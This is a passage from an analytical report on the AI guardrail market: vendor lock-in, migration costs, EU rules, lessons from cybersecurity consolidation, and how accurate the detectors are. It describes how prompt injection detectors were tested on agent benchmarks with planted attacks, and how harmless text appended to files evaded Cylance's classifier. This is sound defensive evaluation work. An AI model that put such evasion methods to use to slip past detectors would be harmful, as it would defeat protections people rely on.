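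The assumption that the vendors' fates are independent is harder to defend. Many startups depend on the same investors, and a shortage of venture money like the one in early 2023 would affect them together. In the extreme case, where all four vendors always share the same fate, the shop has a 61% chance of going three years without any of them being sold or closing, instead of 14%. But it also has a 39% chance that all four will be sold or close, compared with about 2% if they are independent. A shop that buys some tools from startups and others from established companies is less exposed to that risk, because a funding shortage is unlikely to affect both in the same way.

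## How hard it is to change vendor

A company that buys several AI safety tools will probably have to replace one of them within a few years, and may want to replace another because a competitor's is better. A customer is locked in when the cost of changing supplier keeps it with a product it would otherwise leave. With these tools, most of that cost comes from the customer's own work fitting the product to its systems.

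### What moves and what doesn't

If the online shop replaced its guardrail and the accompanying observability tool, it could reuse some of that work but would have to redo the rest.

| Part | What the shop can take with it | What it has to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the application's code | The code around them | Each call, in the new product's format |
| Custom policies | The rules in plain words | The same rules in the new product's settings |
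| Tuned thresholds | The error rates it was aiming for | The numbers themselves |
| Stored logs and test sets | Usually files containing the records | Field names, links between records, dashboards |
| Staff habits | Written procedures | Training, and a sense of which alerts matter |
| Audit records that name the product | The old records | Current policies, certificates and answers to clients' questionnaires |
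| Discount for buying a suite | Nothing | The price of everything else in the suite |

Policies are easy to lose in a move because part of them may be in a company's own code. LLM Guard only reported whether a message had passed, and the application's code determined what happened next. Many gateways instead have settings to block, redact or log each kind of content. Ben therefore advises users to move their rules for handling scan results as well as their list of scanners. He also advises them to check which scanners they use, since in his experience it is usually about four of the 35.

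Thresholds don't transfer between vendors, because a score of 0.8 from one detector may mean something quite different from 0.8 from another. The shop has to set the new threshold using its own messages.

Customers can usually export their logs and test sets as files. Humanloop let departing customers export their files, earlier versions, logs and evaluations. *Exports of Datasets and Audit Logs* (Deichmann, 2025) describes how Langfuse added exports of test sets and audit logs in two common formats. But customers may have to convert the files before another product can read them. Weights & Biases, which wanted Humanloop's customers, published import instructions but said it hadn't been able to obtain a real export file, so customers might have to adapt the code.

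Masked data can cause a worse problem. Some guardrails replace a customer's name with a placeholder before the model sees it, then restore the name in the reply. If the shop keeps the masked logs but loses the list that matches placeholders to names, it can't tell whose order a conversation was about.

The test set is probably the most valuable thing to keep. The shop can use a few thousand of its own messages, correctly labelled as attacks or harmless, to set up and compare any guardrails it considers later.

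Losing a suite discount can cost a customer more than all the engineering work of switching. Suppose a vendor sells five security products, including a guardrail, at a list price of $50,000 each, and gives 20% off to customers who take all five. The suite costs $200,000. A customer who drops the guardrail loses the discount and pays $200,000 for the other four. Dropping it saves nothing, so switching to a specialist's guardrail has to be worth the full price of the new one.

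### Three designs

The cost of leaving also depends on where the guardrail sits.

| Design | To change to a rival | If the vendor disappears | Hardest to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library inside the application | Edit every place that calls it | It keeps running without updates | Calls in the code |
| Gateway between the application and the model | Change the address the application uses | Requests fail until engineers reroute them | Rules, logs and masked data held in the gateway |
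| Feature of a model provider or security suite | Possibly change the model or renegotiate the suite | A sudden end is less likely, but the owner can drop the feature | The tie to another product |

Ben, whose employer sells a gateway, argues that a library protects only the parts of an application where somebody remembered to call it, while a gateway checks everything that passes through. That is a real advantage as companies add agents. His speed comparison is less fair because he compares different kinds of checks. He gives 100 milliseconds to five seconds for a library's model-based scanners and a few milliseconds for a gateway's simple pattern checks, but pattern checks are fast in a library too.

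Even with a gateway, some calls stay in the code. Wang (2026), writing for another gateway company, TrueFoundry, explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway can't observe an agent's planning, document retrieval or tool use if these never pass through it. The shop would still need a check beside the tool that cancels orders, and would have to move that check separately.

With a little planning, library users can switch vendors almost as easily as gateway users. If 40 parts of the shop's software call the guardrail directly, engineers have to change 40 calls. If those parts instead call one function that the shop wrote, and only that function calls the guardrail, engineers have to change just one call.

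A model provider's guardrail is easy to adopt but can be awkward to leave, because the shop may lose its protection when it changes models. A gateway is probably the easiest to replace if the shop keeps its own copies of the rules and logs. But it also fails the most abruptly, so the shop needs a tested way to send requests around it.

### One migration, step by step

Suppose the shop has chosen a new guardrail and wants to replace the old one without a gap in protection. It spends two weeks connecting the new tool and rewriting its rules. It then runs both tools for two weeks, but only the old one can block anything, while the new one records what it would have done. Both have to receive the original messages, because otherwise the attacks that the old guardrail stopped would never reach the new one.

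In the first week of the comparison, the shop receives 70,000 harmless messages and some attacks. Staff read and label every message that either tool flags.

| Flagged by | Harmless messages | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 350 | 50 |
| Only the old guardrail | 350 | 10 |
| Only the new guardrail | 1,750 | 30 |

The new guardrail caught 80 attacks and the old one 60, but the new one also flagged 2,100 harmless messages instead of 700. These figures don't yet show which is better, because any guardrail set to flag more messages will tend to catch more attacks and flag more harmless messages. The shop therefore raises the new guardrail's threshold until it would have flagged only 700 harmless messages, the same as the old one. If it still catches 72 attacks at that setting, it is better than the old one, because it catches 12 more attacks a week while flagging the same number of harmless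 messages.

The shop checks the new threshold on the second week's messages, because a threshold chosen to fit one week tends to perform a little better on that week than on others. It also studies the ten attacks that only the old guardrail caught. If they are all of one kind, such as instructions hidden in a foreign language, a special rule might cover them.

This comparison can't reveal attacks that both tools missed, so the shop should also run known attacks from red teaming through both.

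In the fifth week, the new guardrail starts blocking messages for 5% of customers, then for everyone. The shop keeps the old one ready for three more weeks in case something goes wrong. Before ending the contract, the shop exports its logs and opens a few files to check that they are complete.

The whole plan takes eight weeks, not including the time to choose a new vendor. Humanloop gave its customers about seven and a half weeks' notice by email, and less than four weeks' notice publicly. If a guardrail costs $100,000 a year, paying for a second one for eight weeks adds $15,400. Twenty days of an engineer's time at $600 a day adds $12,000. At 20 seconds a message, reading the flagged messages takes up to 23 hours over the two weeks, which adds up to about $900 at $40 an hour. The total is about $28,000.

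### Steady income and weaker pressure

Spread over a three-year contract, $28,000 is a little over $9,000 a year. The old vendor could therefore charge about 9% more than an equally good rival, or let its product get worse by a similar amount, before the shop had a financial reason to leave.

Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, explain that firms offer low introductory prices to win customers over whom they will have power later. They argue that this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition, and is sometimes fiercer. So the shop might get its $28,000 back as a first-year discount. But a discount doesn't protect it from attacks in the third year, and the shop will struggle to bargain over future quality it can't measure.

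Lock-in can also give a vendor the revenue to keep its detector up to date. Suppose a vendor has 40 customers, each paying $100,000 a year, and wins no new ones. If 10% leave every year, it has about 29 customers and $2.9 million in yearly revenue after three years. If 30% leave every year, it has about 14 customers and $1.4 million. A team of ten that studies attacks and retrains the detector might cost $2 million a year, which the vendor could afford only in the first case.

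The first vendor could also dismiss the team and keep most of its customers for a while. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what customers notice. They notice false alarms and price rises far more than missed attacks, so lock-in mainly weakens the pressure to keep prices low and the product convenient. It may harm detection less than it first seems to, and the income may help detection if the vendor's managers care about the product. A study could test this by comparing how often vendors with high and low renewal rates retrain their detectors.

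### Licences and shared formats

An open-source licence lets the shop keep an abandoned guardrail but doesn't provide anyone to maintain it. Ben thinks a company should maintain its own copy only if it has to control the source code and has staff who can look after it indefinitely, because otherwise it takes on extra work for a copy that is no better than the archived one.

Shared data formats make records easier to move. The main one is OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports what it is doing. It provides a way of sending records between systems, which companies can already use. It also provides an agreed set of names for the fields in a record, such as the model's provider or the number of tokens used. Buyers can easily confuse the two. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* still labels the names for AI systems as in development.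 These names moved to their own repository in June 2026, and according to Wang, it had no official release by 21 August.

Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in each of five successive versions. One version replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". If the shop charted errors by provider using the old name, the chart would miss records that used the new one. OpenTelemetry asks makers of existing tools not to change their default version, which prevents some of these surprises but leaves tools using different names.

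Guardrail makers are adopting the format anyway. NVIDIA warns that names may change in the records produced by its guardrail library's newer engine. Microsoft has a record type that links each guardrail decision to the model request or tool call being protected. If two vendors used such a record, the shop could compare their decisions without converting anything. But even a perfect common format would carry over only the history. The shop would still have to translate its rules, set its thresholds and obtain a detector.

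### Contract terms and escrow

A notice period gives the customer time to move. The shop should ask for at least the eight weeks in its migration plan plus the time it needs to choose a vendor, which suggests four to six months. A change-of-control clause lets the customer end the contract without penalty if somebody buys the vendor. This helps if the new owner raises the price or neglects the product, but not if the owner shuts the product down, because the customer then wants the service to continue.

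The compliance firm Copla similarly argues in RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* that a customer can have the right to end a service and still be stuck with it in practice. A better clause would require the vendor, and any company that buys it, to keep the service running and updated for a fixed time. Even this clause would help little if the vendor had no money or staff.

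Under source-code escrow, a vendor deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to customers if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Resivia's *Regulatory Whitepaper* argues that traditional escrow protects intellectual property and was never designed to keep a service running. Resivia sells an alternative, but its criticism seems right for guardrails.

A guardrail's code mostly loads a detection model, passes each message to it and compares the score with a threshold. Most of the protection comes from the model, and Piet and colleagues found that such models get worse without retraining. A customer who received only the code wouldn't even have an outdated model.

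A useful escrow deposit would include the trained model, the labelled attacks, the test set and instructions for retraining. The vendor would have to replace it every month or so, and an engineer should try to build a working guardrail from it before one is needed. The deposit would give the shop some time to find a new vendor, but the shop would get no new attack data after the old vendor closed. Escrow makes more sense for an observability tool, which doesn't have to keep up with attackers.

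### A second supplier

The shop could keep a second guardrail connected and send it a small sample of messages. Its rules and thresholds would already be set, so the shop could switch to it in hours. If each vendor independently had a 15% chance of being sold or closing in a given year, the chance of this happening to both in the same year would be about 2%.

A buyer that keeps a second vendor has to pay for another contract and keep both sets of rules up to date. It also shouldn't let both tools block everything they flag. At the default settings in the migration example, doing so would have stopped all 90 known attacks but raised the number of harmless messages blocked from 700 to 2,450. Two brands may also be less independent than they look if they use the same underlying detector or end up with the same owner. For a small shop, a tested migration plan and a good test set are probably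 better value than a permanent second contract.

### What banks have to do

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risk from their technology suppliers. It defines the services it covers as digital and data services that a supplier provides through technology systems on an ongoing basis (EUR-Lex). The definition sets no minimum supplier size, so it includes a hosted guardrail from a ten-person startup.

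Every such contract must set notice periods and state how the bank will get its data back, in an easily accessible format, if the supplier becomes insolvent or stops operating. The bank must also be able to end the contract if material changes in the supplier's situation could affect the service. Such changes would plausibly include a sale to a company that plans to close the product.

Stricter duties apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. A guardrail on an agent that moves customers' money could well qualify, but one on a chatbot that gives branch opening times almost certainly wouldn't. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the bank must consider how easily it could replace the supplier and how insolvency law would affect its data. The contract must provide a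 transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the bank moves. The bank must also identify alternatives and have a tested exit plan, though it doesn't have to use several suppliers.

For critical functions, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires each contract to have its own realistic exit plan, with a schedule that fits the contract's terms. Over time, the bank can't rely only on certificates or audit reports that the supplier provides. It must also check before signing that the supplier has adequate financial, human and technical resources. A startup with six months of cash may fail that check however good its detector is, so the rules protect banks partly by steering them towards bigger vendors. They could also help startups a little, because a bank with a tested exit plan can take more risk on a young supplier.

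DORA mostly binds small vendors through their contracts with customers. European supervisors directly oversee only suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system, and a young guardrail company is unlikely to be one.

It is less clear whether DORA's rules cover a library that a bank runs on its own machines. Somebody asked in April 2024 whether licensed software of this kind counts as a covered service, but the EU's banking authority rejected the question that July without answering it (EBA 2024). According to the law firm Linklaters, the Commission has since said that the definition should be read broadly. A free library with no contract is an even harder case, because there is no supplier to promise notice or a transition period. If the owner abandons the library and the bank keeps using it, it fits DORA's definition of a "legacy" system.

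Banks also have to record their technology contracts in a register, using templates from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024). Supervisors could use these registers to count the banks that depend on the same guardrail, which nobody can do from vendors' marketing.

### What other customers get

The EU's Data Act may help the online shop, even though it isn't a bank. From 12 January 2027, cloud providers covered by the act can no longer charge customers for switching, including for transferring their data, according to *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026). A hosted guardrail probably counts as a covered service. Small vendors seem to be included, since the law firm Taylor Wessing describes a proposed amendment that would exempt small and mid-sized providers from some switching duties under older contracts. The exemption would apply to contracts concluded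 by 12 September 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. The exempted providers would still be banned from charging for switching.

The Dutch regulator ACM has drafted guidance with a 28-question checklist for contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). A small company without a lawyer could also borrow from the standard cloud clauses in the European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, though no vendor has to accept them.

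The ban doesn't remove most of the cost of leaving a vendor. Providers can still charge for the service and for transferring data while a customer uses two providers in parallel, as the shop does to compare its guardrails. Customers also pay for their own engineering. None of the $28,000 in the migration example was an exit fee, so the ban wouldn't have saved the shop anything.

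## What consolidation did in cybersecurity

Security companies have been buying one another for decades, so their history gives some evidence of how the current acquisitions may affect AI safety tools. New startups kept appearing no matter how many the big companies bought, but customers sometimes lost a product they liked or ended up with one they hadn't chosen.

### Counting the vendors

SecurityWeek's *426 Cybersecurity M&A Deals Announced in 2025* reports that mergers and acquisitions rose 5% from 2024. Nearly three in ten of the 2025 deals involved firms that mainly run or resell other companies' security tools.

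Richard Stiennon's firm, IT-Harvest, tracked 2,337 cybersecurity vendors in 2020, according to SC Media's *The Entire IT Security Industry*. Two undated profiles give later totals of more than 3,200 (Pulse 2.0's *IT-Harvest*) and more than 3,700 (EM360Tech's *Navigating the Complex World of Cybersecurity Products*). By early 2026 the firm tracked over 4,000, according to Stiennon's *Announcing the 2026 Cyber 150* (2026). Only 811 of them had between 50 and 500 employees, so most probably had fewer than 50.

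Stiennon also counts acquisitions with the investment bank AGC Partners, and Raywood (2025) reports their figures in *Largest Number of Cyber Vendor Acquisition Completed in 2024*. The data on closures below comes from the *2025 cyber funding roundup* in The Trident Radar, a recruiter's newsletter.

| Year | Vendors tracked by IT-Harvest | Acquisitions, Stiennon and AGC | Deals, SecurityWeek | Closures, The Trident Radar |
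|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,337 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 332 | 455 | – |
| 2023 | – | 250 | – | – |
| 2024 | About 4,000 (implied) | 362 | 405 | 124 |
| 2025 | – | – | 426 | 190 |
| 2026 | Over 4,000 | – | – | – |

Part of the recorded growth in vendors comes from better counting. Stiennon told KBI.Media's *Why AI Security Will Define The Future Of Digital Defence* (2026) that about 220 security startups launch in a typical year. At that rate, new startups could account for at most about 1,000 of the roughly 1,700 vendors IT-Harvest added to its count between 2020 and 2024, even if no company had closed or been acquired. The rest were probably companies that IT-Harvest had previously missed.

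The deal counts also conflict. Stiennon counted 45% more acquisitions in 2024 than in 2023, while SecurityWeek's *Over 400 Cybersecurity M&A Deals Announced in 2024* found the fewest deals since its count began in 2021. A deal also doesn't always remove a vendor. Of the 599 deals that The Trident Radar counted in 2025, 281 were buyouts, which often leave a company trading under its own name. Still, S&P Global separately estimated that there are more than 3,000 vendors, so the number is clearly in the thousands.

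These figures also give a rough estimate of how often a vendor is sold or closes, which the section on sales and closures had to assume. In 2024, acquisitions and recorded closures totaled about 12% of the vendors on IT-Harvest's list. At that rate, a customer with four independent vendors would have about a 22% chance of going three years without any being sold or closing. The true rate for startups could be higher, because Venture in Security's *Palo Alto isn’t going to buy everyone* points out that failed startups usually disappear without an announcement.

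Stiennon doesn't think 4,000 vendors is too many. About 130 companies sell more than 200 products for collecting and analysing security logs, partly because compliance rules differ between countries and some German buyers have avoided American technology since Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. Many small vendors can therefore survive without competing directly with Palo Alto Networks, though the online shop may never consider most of them.

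### Eleven big buyers

The number of vendors doesn't show who gets most of the sales. Venture in Security's *20 years of cybersecurity consolidation* traces how 11 large companies absorbed about 200 others. Palo Alto Networks absorbed 37 of them and Cisco more than 40. The essay compares this to consolidation in the American defence industry, where contractors merged into a few giants after the Pentagon warned them in 1993 that budgets would shrink. It predicts that security customers will likewise have less choice and the remaining vendors less pressure to innovate.

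Two hundred companies in 20 years is only ten a year, though, and SecurityWeek counted more than 400 deals in each of three recent years. Even if the essay missed many purchases, most deals probably didn't involve the 11 giants. The essay also gives no market shares, which would show whether a few companies now control the market.

*Three types of consolidation in cybersecurity*, an earlier article in the same newsletter, Venture in Security, argues nearly the opposite. It describes a cycle that never finishes. Attackers decide which defences become necessary, so a large vendor can't build the right expertise years in advance. When a new threat appears, startups fill the gap, and large vendors buy the ones that work because they can sell the product to their existing customers. The author now thinks the industry is going through a once-in-a-generation change.

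The two essays agree that a single category of product can consolidate. Data loss prevention, which stops staff from sending out confidential files, used to be sold separately, but many vendors now include it in broader products. One of these was the cloud access security broker, which controls how staff use online services. That market soon consolidated too, and few independent sellers were left after a run of acquisitions reported in 2017, according to TechTarget. Guardrails could easily consolidate as well, even while the number of security startups keeps rising.

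Even buyers have had doubts about consolidation. In March 2018, Mark McLaughlin, then chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, told Axios (*Palo Alto Networks CEO*, 2018) that he expected a lot of consolidation but thought it was "exactly the wrong thing to do", because no one company could create all the innovation. Two weeks earlier, his company had agreed to pay $300 million for Evident.io, a cloud security startup.

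### Wiz

By the middle of 2019, Palo Alto Networks had spent nearly $600 million more on two other cloud security startups, RedLock and Twistlock, and Check Point had bought another, Dome9. The big vendors owned cloud products before Wiz started in 2020, but Wiz outgrew them.

Wiz's software read the settings of a customer's cloud account through the cloud provider's interfaces, so the customer didn't have to install anything on each server. It also combined its findings. For example, it might show that a server open to the internet had a known flaw and held a password to the customer database, so staff could fix that server before hundreds of less dangerous ones.

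Assaf Rappaport, Wiz's chief executive, sold his previous startup, the cloud access security broker Adallom, to Microsoft in 2015. Wiz rejected Google's first offer and got $9 billion more by waiting, according to Fortune's *Wiz founders’ bold bet* (2025). Google (2025) announced in March 2025 that it would pay $32 billion in cash. Wiz reportedly passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue that year, according to Çıtak's *Google completes its largest-ever acquisition with $32 billion Wiz deal* (2026). Competition authorities took 12 months to review the purchase, which closed on 11 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026).

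Many customers had chosen Wiz because it checked Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and belonged to none of them. Google now owns Wiz and has promised that it will keep supporting the other two companies' clouds, according to CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition*. Users of Promptfoo are in a similar position now that OpenAI owns the tool they use to compare models.

Advocates of startups can fairly cite Wiz as evidence. Established companies bought several early rivals, and customers still switched to a newcomer with a better idea. But Wiz stayed independent for only about six years, and it was an extraordinary success. The history of cloud security startups that closed would be a better guide to what a typical customer can expect.

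### Cylance

Cylance made antivirus software that used machine learning to judge whether a file was dangerous before it ran, instead of comparing it with a list of known viruses. BlackBerry, the former phone maker, announced in November 2018 that it would buy the company for $1.4 billion in cash, and completed the purchase in February 2019.

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that they could get most malware past Cylance's detector by adding text copied from a popular video game. Cylance fixed the problem, which probably dated from before the sale. The attack closely resembles current attacks on guardrails, in which harmless-looking text changes a classifier's output.

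In December 2024, BlackBerry agreed to sell Cylance to Arctic Wolf, which monitors other companies' networks, for $160 million in cash and about 5.5 million Arctic Wolf shares. The cash was about 11% of what BlackBerry had paid for Cylance. Arctic Wolf kept the software available as part of its own platform, under the name Aurora, but customers had to deal with a second change of owner in six years.

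CrowdStrike sold a competing product and stayed independent. It went public in June 2019, four months after BlackBerry completed its purchase of Cylance, and is now big enough to be buying Zscaler. Cylance may already have been losing to CrowdStrike when it was sold, so BlackBerry may not have been as poor an owner as the contrast suggests. The fall in Cylance's price also doesn't measure how well its detector worked.

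Larger security companies have had similar trouble. Stiennon says that Symantec and McAfee, which sold antivirus software, tried to expand into other kinds of security through acquisitions, failed, and were eventually broken up. He blames the way companies buy security. The people who choose a firewall are often not the people who choose antivirus software, so a vendor that buys a second product may need a second sales team with its own contacts. AI guardrails add a third group of buyers, since the engineers who build an agent may choose its protection themselves. A firewall company that owns an excellent guardrail may have no relationship with those engineers.

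Fortune's *Cyber Security Startups Face Funding Drought* (2016) describes a shortage of venture money that forced some security startups to sell themselves or cut spending. The industry had far more vendors a decade later, but that did little to help anyone who had relied on a company that ran out of money.

### Kaspersky

Customers can also lose a product because of a government decision. On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The department argued that the Russian government could use the software to spy on Americans or interfere with their computers. Kaspersky denied this. New sales had to stop on 20 July, and updates on 29 September.

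American customers therefore had just over 14 weeks to find a replacement, about twice as long as Humanloop gave its users. Like guardrails, antivirus software needs regular updates, so for people who already owned the product, the second date mattered more.

Kaspersky arranged for roughly a million of its American customers to move to UltraAV, a little-known product from Pango. In September, many of them found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed UltraAV in its place. The companies had announced the change by email, but some users hadn't seen the message or hadn't understood that the switch would be automatic, and a few thought their computers had a virus.

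The transfer avoided a gap in protection, which mattered a lot for users who would never have chosen a replacement themselves. But users were not asked before it gave another company deep access to their computers.

An automatic transfer would work much worse for the online shop's guardrail. Most antivirus users never change the settings, but the shop has its own rules, thresholds and checks alongside its tools. A new vendor that took over the connection could start blocking honest customers the same day. If the contract lets the vendor transfer it to another company, the shop should at least insist on approving any replacement before it handles live messages.

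### One update, 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The update required the software to read 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Trying to read the twenty-first crashed the computer, which often crashed again each time it restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost a combined $5.4 billion.

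The outage affected less than 1% of Windows computers. It caused so much disruption because airlines, hospitals and banks were especially likely to have bought CrowdStrike's software.

To see what concentration changes, suppose 1,000 online shops use guardrails, and each vendor has a 1% chance per year of sending out an update that stops all its customers' agents.

| | One vendor with 1,000 customers | Ten vendors with 100 customers each |
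|---|---|---|
| Average number of shops stopped per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one shop stops this year | 1% | About 10% |
| Chance that all 1,000 stop together | 1% | Practically none |

Each shop faces the same 1% risk either way, so none has a reason to avoid the popular vendor. Grigg's argument about blame implies that shops even have a reason to prefer that vendor, because customers rarely blame a shop for a failure that stopped everyone. But the harm to society is probably greater when all the shops fail at once, because there aren't enough engineers to repair everything and customers can't go to another shop.

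A large vendor may be more careful than ten small ones. If it sent out bad updates half as often, the average number of shops stopped each year would fall from ten to five, but all 1,000 would still stop in the worst year.

The outage drove few customers away. CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue. Its shares fell 28.5% in the third quarter of 2024 (Houlihan Lokey, *Cybersecurity Market Update Q3 2024*) but rose 37% in 2025 (McAlpine, Yegikyan and Pollock, *Cybersecurity Almanac*, 2026). Many customers presumably still thought the product was good, and others may have found it too expensive to leave. CrowdStrike also offered extra products to the customers it had harmed.

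Stiennon, once Fortinet's chief marketing officer, says its products work together better than those of any other big vendor because its own engineers write them with shared code. He says this also means a security flaw in one product can affect the others. He thinks Palo Alto Networks' products are too loosely connected to offer the convenience that customers expect from a platform. If he is right, a vendor that delivers the integration it promised will also make its products more likely to fail together.

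### How far the comparison holds

AI safety tools have to keep up with faster change than most security software. An antivirus program protects an operating system that changes slowly, while the model behind a guardrail may be replaced several times a year. Cylance lost most of its market value over six years, but Piet and colleagues saw a jailbreak detector get much worse in only nine months without updates. An owner who neglected a guardrail during a long integration could therefore ruin it before the integration was finished. Rapid change also gives startups more openings, because a large vendor's product may be designed for last year's agents.

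A guardrail vendor has to send out updates quickly to stop new attacks, which leaves less time for testing and makes a faulty update like CrowdStrike's harder to avoid. The vendor can limit the damage by sending each update to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike now does.

Releasing an update to a few customers first works well when a bad update crashes computers. A bad guardrail update might instead let attacks through without those customers noticing. CrowdStrike knew within minutes that something was wrong, but a guardrail vendor could send a faulty update to every customer and leave it in place for months. To catch the fault, the vendor would have to run a stored set of attacks against every update before release.

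Another difference is that model makers can protect their own models. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they can read its internal activity, which outside vendors usually can't. This looks like a serious threat to anyone selling a separate guardrail.

Security companies have survived that kind of competition before. Stiennon complains that 107 companies sell email security even though, he says, practically every business gets its email from Microsoft, which could protect that email itself. When Wiz started, the cloud providers sold security tools too. Cloud services changed constantly, and a badly configured storage folder could expose customers' data for months before anybody noticed. A sceptic in 2020 could have raised all three objections to an independent cloud security company.

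Wiz succeeded partly because big companies used several clouds and wanted to see them all in one place, and Amazon has little incentive to find faults in Microsoft's cloud. Similarly, a company that uses several AI models may want one guardrail for all of them, and OpenAI has just as little incentive to protect a customer's Claude agent.

Buyers can check a cloud security tool more easily than a guardrail, which weakens the comparison. If Wiz reported that a folder was open to the internet, the customer could look at the setting to confirm it, and could check some other settings for problems Wiz had missed. Buyers can't check a guardrail that way because they don't have a list of the attacks that got through. Wiz could win customers by showing them real problems on the first day, but a company selling a better guardrail may not be able to.

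Wiz also depended on cloud providers letting outside companies read a customer's settings with the customer's consent. A guardrail vendor can read the messages going in and out of a model, but the makers of the leading models generally don't let it see what happens inside them. If the best detectors need that access, model makers could keep those detectors for themselves, and cloud security would be a misleading precedent.

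Stiennon dismisses the idea that a few platforms will take over security, but he told KBI.Media that AI security would no longer exist as a separate industry by the end of 2026, because all security products would contain AI. His definition of the industry includes companies that use AI for ordinary security work, and the prediction is easier to believe for them. With less than a month left in 2026, Prompt Security's map still lists more than 300 AI security companies that aren't older firms in a new category.

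## Whether the tools do what sellers claim

A guardrail may be 99% accurate, as its seller advertises, and still be a poor product. Attacks are rare, so a tool can reach that accuracy largely by classifying harmless messages correctly.

### Mostly false alarms

Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. The online shop receives 100,000 inputs, and one in 1,000 is an attack. The guardrail catches 95 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. Staff who review the 1,094 alarms will find that 91% are false.

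Sellers often test on a collection that contains far more attacks, which makes the same guardrail look quite different:

| | Test set, half attacks | The shop's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50,000 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Attacks caught | 47,500 | 95 |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 500 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 99% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |
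| Accuracy of a tool that never flags anything | 50% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that a tool classifies correctly. At the shop, a tool that did nothing would score higher than the guardrail, because it would misclassify only the 100 attacks. The guardrail's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half its alarms to be real. If one input in 100 were an attack, about half the alarms would be real even with a false positive rate of 1%.

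Protect AI tested the second version of its prompt injection detector, which LLM Guard uses, on 20,000 prompts. The company reported that the detector was 95.25% accurate and caught 99.74% of attacks, and that 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that about half the prompts were attacks and that the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. At the shop, that error rate would produce about 9,300 false alarms for every 100 attacks caught.

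### Detectors inside an agent

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) asked whether published scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. When the shop's agent looks up order 123, a detector may check the database record for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If the detector flags a harmless record, the agent can't finish the job.

Liu tested 15 detectors on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. BIPIA contains emails, tables and code, but no working agent.

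AgentDojo and τ-bench list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the tools' outputs. These outputs contained no attacks, so any alarm they triggered was false. Liu then added attacks that other researchers had published, ran the same calls again, and labelled every output that changed as an attack.

The table gives false alarms at each detector's normal setting. To compare detection rates fairly, Liu then set every detector to flag 1% of the harmless inputs in each test. The last two rows are for general-purpose language models that Liu asked to judge each output given the user's request.

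| Detector and year | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS, 2023 | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Protect AI v1, 2023 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| Protect AI v2, 2024 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
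| Protect AI v2-small, 2024 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| TestSavant, 2024 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1, 2024 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard, 2025 | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (small), 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (large), 2025 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
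| Qualifire Sentinel, 2025 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Sentinel v2, 2025 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron, 2026 | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor, 2026 | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender, 2026 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs, 2026 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
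| Qwen model as judge | – | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama model as judge | – | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

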